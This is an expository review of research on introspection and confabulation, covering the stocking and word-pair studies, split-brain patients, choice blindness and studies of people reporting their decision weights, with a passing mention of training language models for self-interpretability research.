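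Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 in her head while thinking aloud might say "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two". She is voicing words she was already thinking. If she is imagining how a sofa would fit into a room, she has to turn images into words. According to Ericsson and Simon, this may slow her down but does not change the order of her thoughts. If the experimenter asks her to explain each step of the multiplication, the task changes, because she may never have thought about why she split 17 into 10 and 7 and now has to look for a reason.

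Practice also reduces what a person can report. A child working out 6 times 7 may count up in sixes and can describe each step. An adult just knows that the answer is 42. She can't report how it came to her, and asking her sooner would not help.

Reports made after a task are most reliable when the task took only a few seconds and the report follows immediately. Much of the information is then still in short-term memory, or easy to retrieve with its help. After a longer task or a longer wait, people have to search long-term memory, where they may miss some thoughts and mix in others from similar occasions. A general question such as "How do you choose a flat?" makes this worse, because people can answer it from their beliefs about themselves without recalling any particular flat.

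A retrospective explanation is therefore unreliable, because the person may have forgotten her thoughts and because those thoughts may never have included the cause. Thinking aloud helps only with the forgetting. If the tenant had thought aloud during the viewing, she might have said "the rent's fine" and "lovely light". Those remarks would establish that she noticed both, but not that she would have refused the flat without the light. She or a researcher would still have to infer whether she would have, though from better evidence than she has a month later.

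### Remembering a decision or making it again

Psychologists know little about how people remember their own decisions. Mazor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 617 studies of episodic memory (memory of particular past events) and note that none measured whether participants could remember their own actions or decisions.

Memories of one's own decisions are hard to test. Someone who has walked through a maze may say she turned right at a junction because she remembers doing so. Or she may look at the junction and realise that she *would* have turned right, which she could work out from her self-model or by making the decision again. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by telling participants to perform arbitrary actions, such as putting a pen in a cup. Participants can't later reason that they would never have put it there, since the experimenter may have told them to. But this also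 removes the decision, so researchers learn little about how people remember choosing.

Another approach is to look at untypical choices, which can distinguish memory from reconstruction when overall accuracy barely does. Suppose that a woman turns right at 90 of 100 similar junctions and left at the other 10, and is later asked which way she turned at each. If she remembers nothing and always answers "right", she will be correct about all 90 right turns and none of the left turns. If she answers by making each decision again with the same tendencies, she will be correct about 82 times in total, but on average about only one of the left turns. If her memory is 85 per cent reliable for turns in either direction, she will be correct about 85 times in total, including about 8 or 9 of the left turns.

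Experimenters could also change what a person wants or knows between the decision and the question. Suppose the tenant has got a dog since she moved in. If she answers by imagining making the decision again, the park across the road will seem a strong reason, but if she retrieves a memory of the viewing, she should mention the park only if she thought about it then.

False memories can also show where an answer came from. Seghezzi and colleagues, in work that Mazor and colleagues describe as still in preparation, used the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people rearrange objects step by step to match a target. When later shown arrangements they had not produced, participants were more likely to falsely remember those that would have been valid steps towards the goal than similar-looking ones that could not have been. They seem to have filled gaps in their memory of solving the puzzle with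 their knowledge of how they would solve it. Chew and colleagues found that, several months after an intelligence test, participants recalled correctly answering questions they had never seen. Participants had no trace of those answers to retrieve, so the memories must have come from something else.

People sometimes reveal that they are inferring what they did rather than remembering it. Patients with Alzheimer's disease who are asked whether they read the paper that morning tend to reply that they always read it in the morning. Unlike the patients who confabulate, they cite a habit without claiming to remember that morning. A tenant who says "I always go for the cheapest, so it must have been the price" likewise shows that she is inferring her reason from a habit.

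Making the decision again can also correct a mistaken self-model. A tenant who believes she cares mostly about price might find that the light still attracts her. Only she can do this, and her answer will reflect any lasting influence on her choices. It will miss a temporary one, such as the headache that made a quiet street appealing that day, unless she remembers it and can imagine its effect.

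### Whether remembering requires a trace

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who correctly works out her past, without retrieving anything from it, remembers it. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued in *Remembering* (1966) that she doesn't, and that her account is at best a lucky or well-informed guess. On their causal theory, a person remembers an event only if she experienced it and the experience left a trace that helps produce her present account.

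Martin and Deutscher describe a painter who paints what he takes to be an imaginary farmyard. He actually saw just such a farmyard as a child, and that experience guided his painting. They count this as remembering, although he does not believe he is remembering anything. By the same reasoning, a tenant who explains her decision by saying "I suppose it was the light" may be remembering something about it even though she thinks she is guessing.

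In *Mental Time Travel* (2016), Kourken Michaelian argues that remembering is a way of imagining the past, much as planning involves imagining the future. On his view, a person remembers an event from her past if a properly functioning, and therefore reliable, system for imagining such events produces her representation of it. The system often uses stored information from the event, but it does not have to, so remembering does not require a memory trace. Michaelian supports this view with evidence that remembering and imagining the future rely on many of the same brain processes.

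Defenders of traces reply that memory errors often depend on what happened. People who hear a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream" often falsely remember hearing "sleep". The philosopher Sarah Robins argues that they must have retained something from the list to make that particular mistake. Michaelian can accept that traces explain these errors while denying that every memory needs a trace. He distinguishes misremembering, in which a reliable system gives a wrong result, from confabulation, in which the system is unreliable even if the result happens to be right.

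On both theories, a tenant remembers her reason if she retrieves a trace of deciding at the living-room window and reliably builds an account around it. The theories differ over a tenant who has no useful trace but knows her habits and correctly says "the price". She does not remember her reason on the causal theory, but she may on Michaelian's theory if she reconstructs the decision itself and does not merely state a fact about her habits. She would have said "the price" even if the light had been her reason, so under the definitions used here her answer is a true confabulation.

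The verdicts reverse for a patient who invents most of his memories but still has one intact trace. If that trace leads him to say, correctly, that he sold his shop because of his health, he remembers this according to the causal theory but not according to Michaelian's, because the system that produced the answer is unreliable.

Tracking doesn't always require a trace in the person's own head either. Suppose the tenant told a friend her reason on the day of the decision, later forgot it completely, and learned it again from the friend. Her report now depends on what she told the friend, which may have depended on the decision. Martin and Deutscher don't count this relearning as remembering, because the connection runs outside the person. Michaelian has less reason to exclude it if the tenant uses what the friend said to reconstruct the event. Whichever theory is right, a listener who wants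 to know why she took the flat can learn as much from her as from the friend.

Even with a trace, a person can remember a decision without remembering its cause. The tenant could have stored the view from the window, her pleasure in it and the words "I'll take it". She never experienced the fact that she would have refused a darker flat, so no trace could simply preserve it. Similarly, Parr and Pezzulo's simulated agent could replay its route correctly and still give the wrong reason for it. A causal theorist could say that the tenant remembers the considerations and infers which of them determined her decision.

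Michaelian's theory does not require the cause to have been part of the experience, but it must specify when a system for reconstructing reasons is reliable. The tenant who always answers "the price" is right about most of her decisions, but wrong about every one that was settled by something else.

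## Experiments in which people misreported the causes of their behaviour

Experimenters who control the real cause of a choice can tell when people give the wrong reason for it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports experiments of this kind on everyday choices and judgments, and reviews earlier ones in which people had missed an influence on their behaviour.

### Influences that people overlooked

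In the best-known of these studies, Nisbett and Wilson pretended to run a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nisbett and Wilson found this by accident, after failing to influence choices with smells. Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewers asked directly.

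Since the pairs were identical, a shopper who said that hers had the finest weave was mistaken, but she may have been partly right about why she chose it. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people look along a display from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen most of it. If this habit made the last pair seem finer to her, then position influenced her choice through the pair's apparent fineness, which was the immediate cause. The study is good evidence that people did not know position had influenced them, but it does not show that the reasons they gave played no part.

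In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Learning "ocean–moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average frequency of the target answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

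At these rates, about half of the students who gave a target answer after a cue would have given it anyway. "My mother uses Tide" could be a correct explanation for them. It could also be part of the explanation for the others, if the cue only helped a familiar name come to mind. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their participants may often have been right to name some other factor as more important.

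When asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the word pairs had probably affected them. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the cue had influenced. The results ranged from 0 to 244 per cent, so for some words nobody reported an influence, while for others more than twice as many students reported one as had probably experienced it.

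People who correctly explain their behaviour may still be guessing. In a 1931 experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When questioned persistently, slightly less than a third said that the moving cord had helped. But Maier had first shown some participants another hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found to be useless. All of them said the useless hint had helped and denied that the moving cord had. This makes it doubtful that the people who correctly named the moving cord had noticed its effect.

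Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their responses with causal theories, which they learn from their culture or work out from which things seem to go together. They imagine asking a man why he enjoyed a party. He says he liked the people there, because he believes that is why people generally enjoy parties. The only private information he uses is a quick check that his six worst enemies were not there. Nisbett and Wilson think such theories are often true, and that people go wrong mainly by applying them to the wrong case.

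### Outsiders who gave the same explanations

If people explain themselves with common theories, outsiders who know those theories should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long file about a job applicant and rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. Five factors varied. Some files mentioned that the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and some readers expected to meet her. The readers then said how each factor had influenced each rating.

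Nisbett and Bellows calculated the actual influence of a factor by comparing the average ratings of readers with and without it. They also asked observers, who had not seen the file, general questions such as how someone's being attractive would affect how much they liked her. The correlations were as follows:

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual influences |
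|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers were right about what influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the actual influences. On the other three ratings, the readers agreed with the observers and both groups were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

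This standard is sensible, but the experiment applies it loosely because each correlation compares averages for only five factors. If those five are a sample of the factors that Nisbett and Bellows could have tested, the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of about −0.85 to 0.91 for the correlation on the sympathy rating. The readers' accuracy on that rating could therefore have been anywhere from very poor to excellent.

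Comparing averages can also miss what individuals know. If the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant two points more and the other half two points less, and each reader reported this correctly, the average influence and the average report would both be zero. An observer who guessed that coffee makes no difference would match both averages, even though each reader knew how the coffee had affected her and he did not. In 1978, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected to the statistical tests in several of these studies. They reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own processes. Morris and colleagues later estimated the influences on choices separately for each person, which avoids the problem with averages.

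Smith and Miller also thought the test unfair, because each reader saw only one version of the file and the actual influence was measured by comparing versions. This excuses a wrong answer, but a reader who says that the coffee lowered her opinion is claiming that she would have rated the applicant higher without it. If she had no way of knowing this, she was guessing.

Another psychologist, Peter White, argued that accuracy about causes is a poor measure of introspection, because a person may know all her thoughts and still misjudge which of them caused her behaviour. On this view, the 1977 results cast doubt on people's explanations but provide little evidence about how well people know their own thoughts. Nisbett and Wilson did not dispute that people have such knowledge.

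*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that participants may have responded to demand characteristics, the cues from which people guess what an experimenter expects. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The experimenter apologised for the noise and asked whether it had affected their ratings. The noise had made no detectable difference, but 55 per cent said that it had lowered at least one rating. They may have believed this, or they may have taken the apology as a sign that the experimenter expected that answer. The 1981 paper also argues that agreement between participants and observers is a confounded test of access. In the intelligence ratings, for example, the two groups may have agreed because both relied on the same theory, or because the participants introspected correctly and the observers guessed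 correctly.

Wilson later thought that the 1977 article had gone too far. In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), he still held that people must infer the causes of responses that arise unconsciously, but accepted that they have privileged access to the causes of responses that arise from conscious thought. In *Consciousness, Introspection, and the Adaptive Unconscious* (2010), Hofmann and Wilson likewise treat as an open question how far people can become aware of what is unconscious.

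### When the speaking half of the brain lacks the cause

In Nisbett and Wilson's studies, some information about the real cause may have reached the person and gone unused. That possibility is largely ruled out in research on split-brain patients. Surgeons had cut these patients' corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. Each half receives the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left half controls speech. If a picture appears briefly to the left of where such a patient is looking, the image reaches only the right half of the brain and not the half that controls speech.

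In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient, P.S., two pictures at once. His left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. He then chose matching pictures from a set. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

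The left hemisphere could see the left hand pointing to the shovel but had no information about the snow, so it explained the choice from the information it had. If the right hemisphere had seen a picture of a garden and still chosen the shovel, the left would have had the same evidence and presumably given the same answer. Its explanation of the left hand's choice was therefore a confabulation in the strict sense. In another test, the experimenters showed the right hemisphere an instruction to walk. The patient stood up, and when they asked him where he was going, he said he wanted to get a Coke.

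Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that continually looks for explanations of what the person does and feels, and that everyone has one. The tests support the existence of an interpreter better than they support its presence in everyone. They show what a speaking system can do when it lacks the relevant information, but not how often an intact brain lacks it. In most people, the corpus callosum would have carried information about the snow to the left hemisphere. The patients were also few and had had epilepsy for years, and P.S. was unusual in how much language his right hemisphere understood.

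These patients don't always invent an answer when they lack information. When experimenters flash a picture to the right hemisphere and ask what it was, patients commonly say they saw nothing. But P.S. was asked to explain an action he could see himself take. He gave the most likely explanation, as Parr and Pezzulo's simulated agent did when it had to explain a maze it had never entered, although unlike the agent he could have said that he didn't know.

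### Explaining a choice one never made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to put healthy people in a similar position. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen picture across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. On three trials, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each card and handed over the face the participant had rejected. The picture was out of sight for about two seconds.

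After excluding two participants who saw through the trick, Johansson and colleagues had 354 switched trials. Participants noticed 46 of these switches (13 per cent) at the time, and no more than 26 per cent when switches they identified afterwards were included. They noticed more switches when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice a switch "choice blindness".

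Before revealing the trick, the experimenters described an experiment with such switches to the participants who had not yet voiced suspicion. Of those who had noticed none of the switches, 84 per cent believed that they would have noticed.

Johansson and colleagues also compared the reasons people gave for switched choices with those they gave for real ones. Raters who did not know which choices had been switched found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain the reasons were. After a switch, participants were no more likely to laugh or to be at a loss for a reason, and their answers were about as long. The one difference was that they commented more on their own motives after a switch, though in only 5 per cent of those reports.

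Some of these reasons could not have been true. A participant who had chosen a picture of a blonde woman, but now held one of a dark-haired woman, might say that she chose it for the dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, as when someone said that she chose a woman for her smile, although the woman in the picture she now held looked solemn. The reports therefore showed both confabulation and some dependence on the original choice. Most of them, such as "she had a nice face", could have been about either picture.

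Johansson and colleagues suggest that the reasons people gave for their real choices may also be confabulated, because they resemble the reasons given for switched choices. The similarity cannot establish this, since the researchers did not know what had attracted participants to the faces they really chose. It does show that a listener could not have told from a speaker's confidence whether she was explaining a real choice or a switched one. This counts against Fiala and Nichols's suggestion that people who confabulate typically have little confidence in their explanations.

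The name "choice blindness" is also slightly misleading. Mouratidou, in *Choice awareness and manipulation blindness*, prefers "manipulation blindness", because participants miss the switch. A participant may have known very well why she preferred the blonde woman when she pointed to her. A few seconds later, she was explaining a preference for someone else, a choice she had never made.

Other experiments have found the same effect. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, repeated the experiment with another 80 participants, who detected 27.5 per cent of the switches. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose between two jams or two teas. The experimenters secretly swapped the contents of the containers, then asked the shoppers to sample their choice again and explain it. Shoppers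 detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. Some studies report that people's later preferences also shift towards the option they wrongly believe they chose.

### Whether people noticed and kept quiet

A participant who notices the switch but explains the wrong face anyway, to be polite or to avoid an awkward moment, is not sincere and so is not confabulating. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews afterwards ruled out such pretence, and many participants were surprised to learn of the trick, which supports him. But people who have just played along with an experimenter may not want to admit it.

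*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) measured pupil dilation, a sign of surprise that participants could not easily hide. In two experiments, 64 people chose between pictures on a computer, and on 8 of 30 trials the screen then showed the picture they had rejected. Their pupils widened more after a switch, whether or not they reported it. Participants also said afterwards that they had noticed switches they did not mention at the time. The paper concludes that participants had detected the switches, and that choice blindness is mostly a reluctance to report them.

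The experiments make it likely that earlier studies overestimated choice blindness, but the pupil measurements do not show by how much. A person's brain can register a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it. Someone who learns about the switches at the end may also recognise only then that she had rejected a picture. The evidence is weakest for switches that participants reported neither during the experiment nor afterwards, since only 11 people in the first experiment had such trials with usable data. Participants also had five seconds to look at each picture before explaining it, and saw no sleight of hand that might have made them distrust their memory.

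### Guided recall of the choice

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people might do better if someone interrupted them or coached them in introspection. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) tried something close to this in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, using the photographs from the 2006 experiment and letting participants take as long as they liked. After two of the three switches, the experimenter asked for reasons in the usual way. After the other switch, the picture lay face down while an interviewer helped the participant recall the moment of choosing.

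The interviewer asks what the person was seeing, hearing and feeling when she began to choose, and brings her back to that moment whenever she starts justifying herself or describing what she usually does. Petitmengin and colleagues look for signs that she is reliving the moment, such as slower speech and an unfocused gaze. They want to learn how she chose as well as what her criteria were. They compare this to getting dressed in the morning, when a woman may know that she picked certain shoes for comfort but not remember briefly imagining how her feet would feel after an hour's walk.

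With this guidance, participants detected 80 per cent of the switches. Without it, they did about as well as participants in the original experiment, who detected roughly 20 per cent. That figure excludes trials after a participant's first detection, because she would then have been on her guard. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of their decision processes but can become aware of them through specific mental acts.

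The result is strong evidence that people retain more about a choice than an ordinary question brings out. It is weaker evidence about their reasons, because the experiment measured whether they noticed the wrong face. Picturing the chosen face again beforehand would help a participant notice the substitution, even if she were mistaken about what had attracted her to that face. Testing her reasons would require a choice with a known cause. For example, shoppers could go through the same guided recall after choosing stockings, to see whether any of them discovered that position had influenced their choice.

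### What a predictive self-model adds

A self-model that combines expectations with evidence can explain all these results. In the shoppers' self-models, position had almost no prior probability as a reason for liking stockings. The students remembered the word pairs but probably had no clear trace of the pairs affecting their answers, so they relied on their beliefs about what usually makes a brand come to mind. Surgery had cut the route through which P.S.'s left hemisphere could have learned about the snow. In the card trick, a participant's memory of her choice competed with the picture in her hand and her well-founded belief that one photograph does not turn into another.

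Some invented figures illustrate how that belief could outweigh a feeling that the picture is wrong. Suppose a participant has this feeling in 90 per cent of cases when the picture has been switched and in 5 per cent of cases when it has not. The feeling is then 18 times as likely after a switch. If she starts out thinking there is a one in a thousand chance that the experimenter would switch the pictures, the feeling should raise her estimate to only about 2 per cent, and she will reasonably conclude that she must have chosen the face she was handed. If she starts out thinking the chance is one in ten, the same feeling should raise her estimate to 67 per cent, and she will probably object.

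Guided recall should therefore help by making her memory more reliable, and distrust of the experimenter by raising the prior probability of a mismatch. The second effect also occurs. In three experiments, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* found that participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

But simpler accounts predict the same results. Recalling a face helps anyone to recognise it, and people may find it easier to point out a mistake to someone who has already made several. Nisbett and Wilson's proposal that people rely on causal theories to explain their own behaviour accounts for the stocking and word-pair results without a layered model of the self. Vogel notes in a thesis on how people detect such switches that very little is known about the mechanisms.

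The accounts do differ on what a participant privately believes. If an experimenter's apparent competence changes her belief about which face she chose, it should also change her answer to an anonymous question, when she has no social reason to hold back. If it only makes her less willing to complain, her anonymous answer should stay the same. Even a change in that answer would support only the idea that people weigh memories against expectations. It would not show that one level of her brain predicts what another will do, which is what distinguishes the predictive self-model account.

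The theory also leaves open how often people's expectations override the evidence in daily life, and these experiments were not designed to measure that. Nisbett and Wilson say that they chose most of their situations because they expected people to be wrong about them, though their own predictions were no better than their participants' reports. Johansson and colleagues point out that someone who reaches for a bottle of beer very rarely ends up holding a glass of milk. Their participants, like P.S., gave sincere reasons without access to a relevant cause, and most did not suspect that cause. Measuring how common this is outside the laboratory would require a representative sample of ordinary choices and independent evidence of what caused each one.

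## Experiments in which people reported their decision processes accurately

Few people would suspect that they had chosen a pair of stockings because it was the right-most one. But many everyday choices depend on features that people can name, such as a flat's rent, size and location. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested how well people know the weight they give such features.

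In the first of five studies, 237 American adults chose 100 times between two imaginary homes to rent. Each time, they saw a table comparing the homes on nine attributes, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. Afterwards, they rated how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used certain shortcuts.

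The second study, with 251 people, used a new set of pairs for each person, in case the first results depended on the particular homes. In the third, 235 people chose between real films, and the table showed each film's ratings for qualities such as plot, dialogue and cinematography. At the end, they had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

### Recovering the process from the choices

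Morris and colleagues inferred each person's decision process by fitting models to her choices. In the standard model, a person multiplies a home's score on each attribute by the weight she gives that attribute, and adds up the results:

V(A) = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w₉A₉

Here V(A) is the value of home A, A₁ is its score on the first attribute, from 0 to 1, and w₁ is the weight of that attribute, from −1 to 1. An attribute with a negative weight counts against a home. The model also allows for inconsistency:

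P(choose A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β[V(A) − V(B)]))

The larger β is, the more reliably the person chooses the home she values more.

People often simplify this calculation, so the researchers also allowed for three shortcuts. A person may consider only one attribute, weight several attributes equally, or note which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. Some of these shortcuts can be combined, which gives six possible methods, including the standard one.

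Some invented figures show how choices can reveal the method. Suppose that home A scores 0.6 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. One person gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, while another goes by size alone:

both attributes: V(A) = 0.47, V(B) = 0.555

size alone: V(A) = 0.6, V(B) = 0.5

If β is 10, the first person will choose A with a probability of 0.30 and the second with a probability of 0.73. One choice of A is weak evidence of which method someone used. But someone who went by size alone would be nearly 90 times as likely as the first person to choose A in all five of five such pairs.

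The researchers calculated how probable each person's 100 choices were under each method, averaging over the possible weights and values of β. Averaging penalises flexible methods that could fit almost any set of choices. They checked the procedure on simulated people whose methods and weights they knew. It identified the right shortcuts for more than 80 per cent of them, and the estimated weights correlated almost perfectly with the true ones.

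Only 40 per cent of the real participants seemed to use the standard model. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, and Morris and colleagues think this assumption led those researchers to misjudge how well people know their own decision processes.

The models still simplify by assuming that people keep the same weights throughout and that attributes do not interact. Attributes would interact if, for example, someone minded traffic only in a home without a garden. Morris and colleagues argue that such errors add noise, which makes people look less accurate than they are. The weights also describe a pattern in people's choices, not the steps their brains took, so the studies test only whether people can describe the pattern.

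### How accurate the reports were

For each person, the researchers correlated the nine weights she reported with the nine they had estimated from her choices. The results were as follows:

| Measure | Homes, same pairs for all | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average correlation, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
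| Average error in a weight | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| People who reported their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The average error is also useful because a correlation can hide some mistakes. Someone who reported every weight at half its true size would score a perfect 1. The second row is there because about half the people who chose between homes used only one attribute, and could score close to 1 just by naming it. People who used more than one attribute did nearly as well.

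People knew less about their method than about their weights. More than half got at least one shortcut wrong, though the share who got them all right was two to three times the 17 per cent expected from guessing. People were about twice as likely to report a shortcut they had used as one they had not.

Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Neither reasoning ability nor experience of choosing homes or films predicted it, nor did questionnaires about how much insight people think they have. Some of the variation may be noise, since each correlation is based on only nine pairs of numbers. The researchers excluded roughly a fifth of the people they recruited, including some who misunderstood the questions or admitted to paying little attention, so the averages probably overstate the general population's accuracy.

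Even so, the result for the weights surprised specialists. The researchers described the home study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict its results. On average, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The scientists' average prediction for the method, 36 per cent fully correct, was almost exactly right.

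### What observers could work out

The observers in Nisbett and Wilson's article had guessed at general influences without seeing the file. For their last two studies, Morris and colleagues gave observers much more information. They paired each observer with one of the original participants, or "deciders", and showed the observer all 100 of that person's choices. The observer looked at each pair of options for seven seconds, learned which one the decider had chosen, and pressed the same button. The observer then answered the same questions about the decider's weights and method. Unlike the deciders, the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

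The deciders still did better than the observers. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. The deciders' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights for homes, and five times as much for films. Deciders were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely to report the method correctly. The evidence for this second advantage is weaker, because the difference for films was not statistically significant when the researchers gave partial credit for methods that fitted the choices fairly well.

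The gap between the deciders and the observers is evidence against the idea that people explain such choices only with widely shared theories, because the observers presumably knew the same theories. The deciders are also unlikely to have relied only on observing their own choices, since the observers had seen the same choices and had more reason to study them.

The deciders did not necessarily have information that was missing from their behaviour. The fitted models recovered the weights from the choices alone, and an ideal observer could have done the same. Human observers would have had to infer the weights from 1,800 table entries, which is more than anyone can do by eye, whereas the deciders evidently had an easier way to find them.

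Participants may have relied on memories of what they thought while deciding. A woman who had said "too small" to herself about dozens of homes could infer that size mattered to her, using evidence that no observer had. Carruthers would regard this as interpretation of private sensory evidence, so the result is compatible with both his theory and direct introspection.

They may instead have relied on what they already knew about their preferences. A woman who hates noise can report that traffic mattered a lot to her without recalling any of the 100 choices. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap. Observers who resembled their decider demographically were no more accurate than others, and deciders with more experience of choosing homes or films did no better. The tables were also unlike everyday choices. But these checks are indirect. Two women of the same age and race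 may disagree about kitchens, and someone can know that she hates noise without having rented many homes.

An earlier experiment suggests more strongly that accurate reports may draw on prior knowledge. In *Bridging self-report and choice modelling to investigate the accuracy of self-inferred preferences*, Carlson, Yu and Crockett asked 67 people to make 52 choices between money for themselves and money for a charity, and another 52 between two kinds of gift card. They estimated each person's preferences from these choices and compared the estimates with the person's own reports. The correlations were between 0.83 and 0.90, including those for reports that 30 of the participants made before choosing anything. These early reports cannot have come from traces of the choices.

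People can thus predict very well how much weight they will give each reward, at least when only two compete. If the people who chose between homes were also predicting their weights, their reports may have depended on lasting preferences that also caused their choices, rather than on anything they retained from deciding. Such reports would change if the preferences changed, but they would not reflect a temporary influence. Knowledge of lasting preferences is a less obvious explanation for the reports of method, although someone could have a settled idea of herself as a person who decides based on a single factor.

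Morris and colleagues propose to settle the matter by changing how people decide in a way the participants could not predict, for instance with subtle visual cues that affect which attributes count, and then asking them how they chose. Experimenters have more freedom with language models, which they can train to give particular weights to the attributes, as Plunkett (2025) did in *Self-Interpretability*.

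The five studies also concern how a person generally chose over a long series of decisions. Someone who correctly reports that she mostly chose homes by size may still give the wrong reason for choosing the one home she picked for its kitchen.

### Motives and self-image

People may be reluctant to admit that they preferred money for themselves to money for a charity. *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* reports five experiments (2,191 participants in all) that compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed. Some choices affected other people and some did not. People's reports correlated strongly with their choices and were more accurate than observers' inferences.

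In two of the experiments, the researchers shifted participants' preferences about benefiting others, and the participants' reports changed accordingly. These experiments come closer than the observer studies to testing whether reports track preferences, because people who only repeated a fixed idea of themselves would have given the same report before and after. But participants could still have learned about the change from their own new choices, or guessed what effect the intervention would have.

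People whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they wanted to benefit others. This is compatible with the high overall accuracy, because if everyone overstated their generosity by the same amount, the reports would all be wrong but would still correlate perfectly with the choices.

Memory shows a similar bias. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, by Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues, reports five experiments with 3,190 people. Participants tended to recall being more generous than they had been, even when they could earn money by recalling accurately. The error occurred mainly among those who had violated their own standards. The payment makes it less likely that they were exaggerating on purpose, and the researchers conclude that people misremember to keep a good opinion of themselves. A self-model could produce a similar error without that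 motive. If a man firmly expects himself to be fair and only vaguely remembers what he gave, his expectation will shift the remembered amount towards a fair one, and the shift will be largest when he was unfair.

### Whether people fail because they are not paying attention

Self-image cannot explain why people deny that position affected their choice of stockings, since there is nothing shameful about being influenced by position. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that people miss many of their mental processes because they are attending to something else. The title refers to an experiment in which viewers busy with a task fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene, though they see the gorilla easily once they look for it. By contrast, a word shown for a hundredth of a second and then masked may be too faint to notice however hard people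 look. Morris proposes that some mental processes are like the gorilla, so that people could become aware of them by attending to them.

He expects this to apply only to the larger steps of a process. For example, people often judge how common homicide is by how easily they can think of examples. With practice, someone might notice that they are searching for examples and that examples come easily, but not how their memory retrieves them. They could also read about this habit and correctly conclude that they have it, without having observed it in themselves. Any test of the proposal therefore has to distinguish closer attention to one's own thinking from a better theory of how people think.

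Many therapists and meditation teachers assume that people can learn to notice such processes, and their clients often report that they have. Morris writes that "aggregated anecdotes do not sum to good evidence", and he finds few experiments on the question. In one, Hahn and colleagues asked people to attend to attitudes they supposedly held unconsciously. People could then report these attitudes accurately, as their later scores on a test of automatic associations confirmed. In another, Carpenter and colleagues gave people feedback on how well their confidence matched their performance in a visual task. Their confidence judgments improved, and the improvement carried over to a memory task.

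The first result concerns an attitude and the second concerns the quality of a decision, so neither shows that people can learn to report causes. The feedback may also have taught people to make better inferences from the same cues. Petitmengin and colleagues used guided recall against choice blindness, but it improved people's knowledge of *what* they had chosen, not necessarily why. Morris himself calls the experimental evidence very limited.

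If attention does help, it may do so only after long practice. Mental events can last only a few hundredths of a second, and a person has to watch for them while also doing the task at hand. Interviewers trained in guided recall often spend half an hour on a single moment. If practice is needed, the proposal is hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure on too little training.

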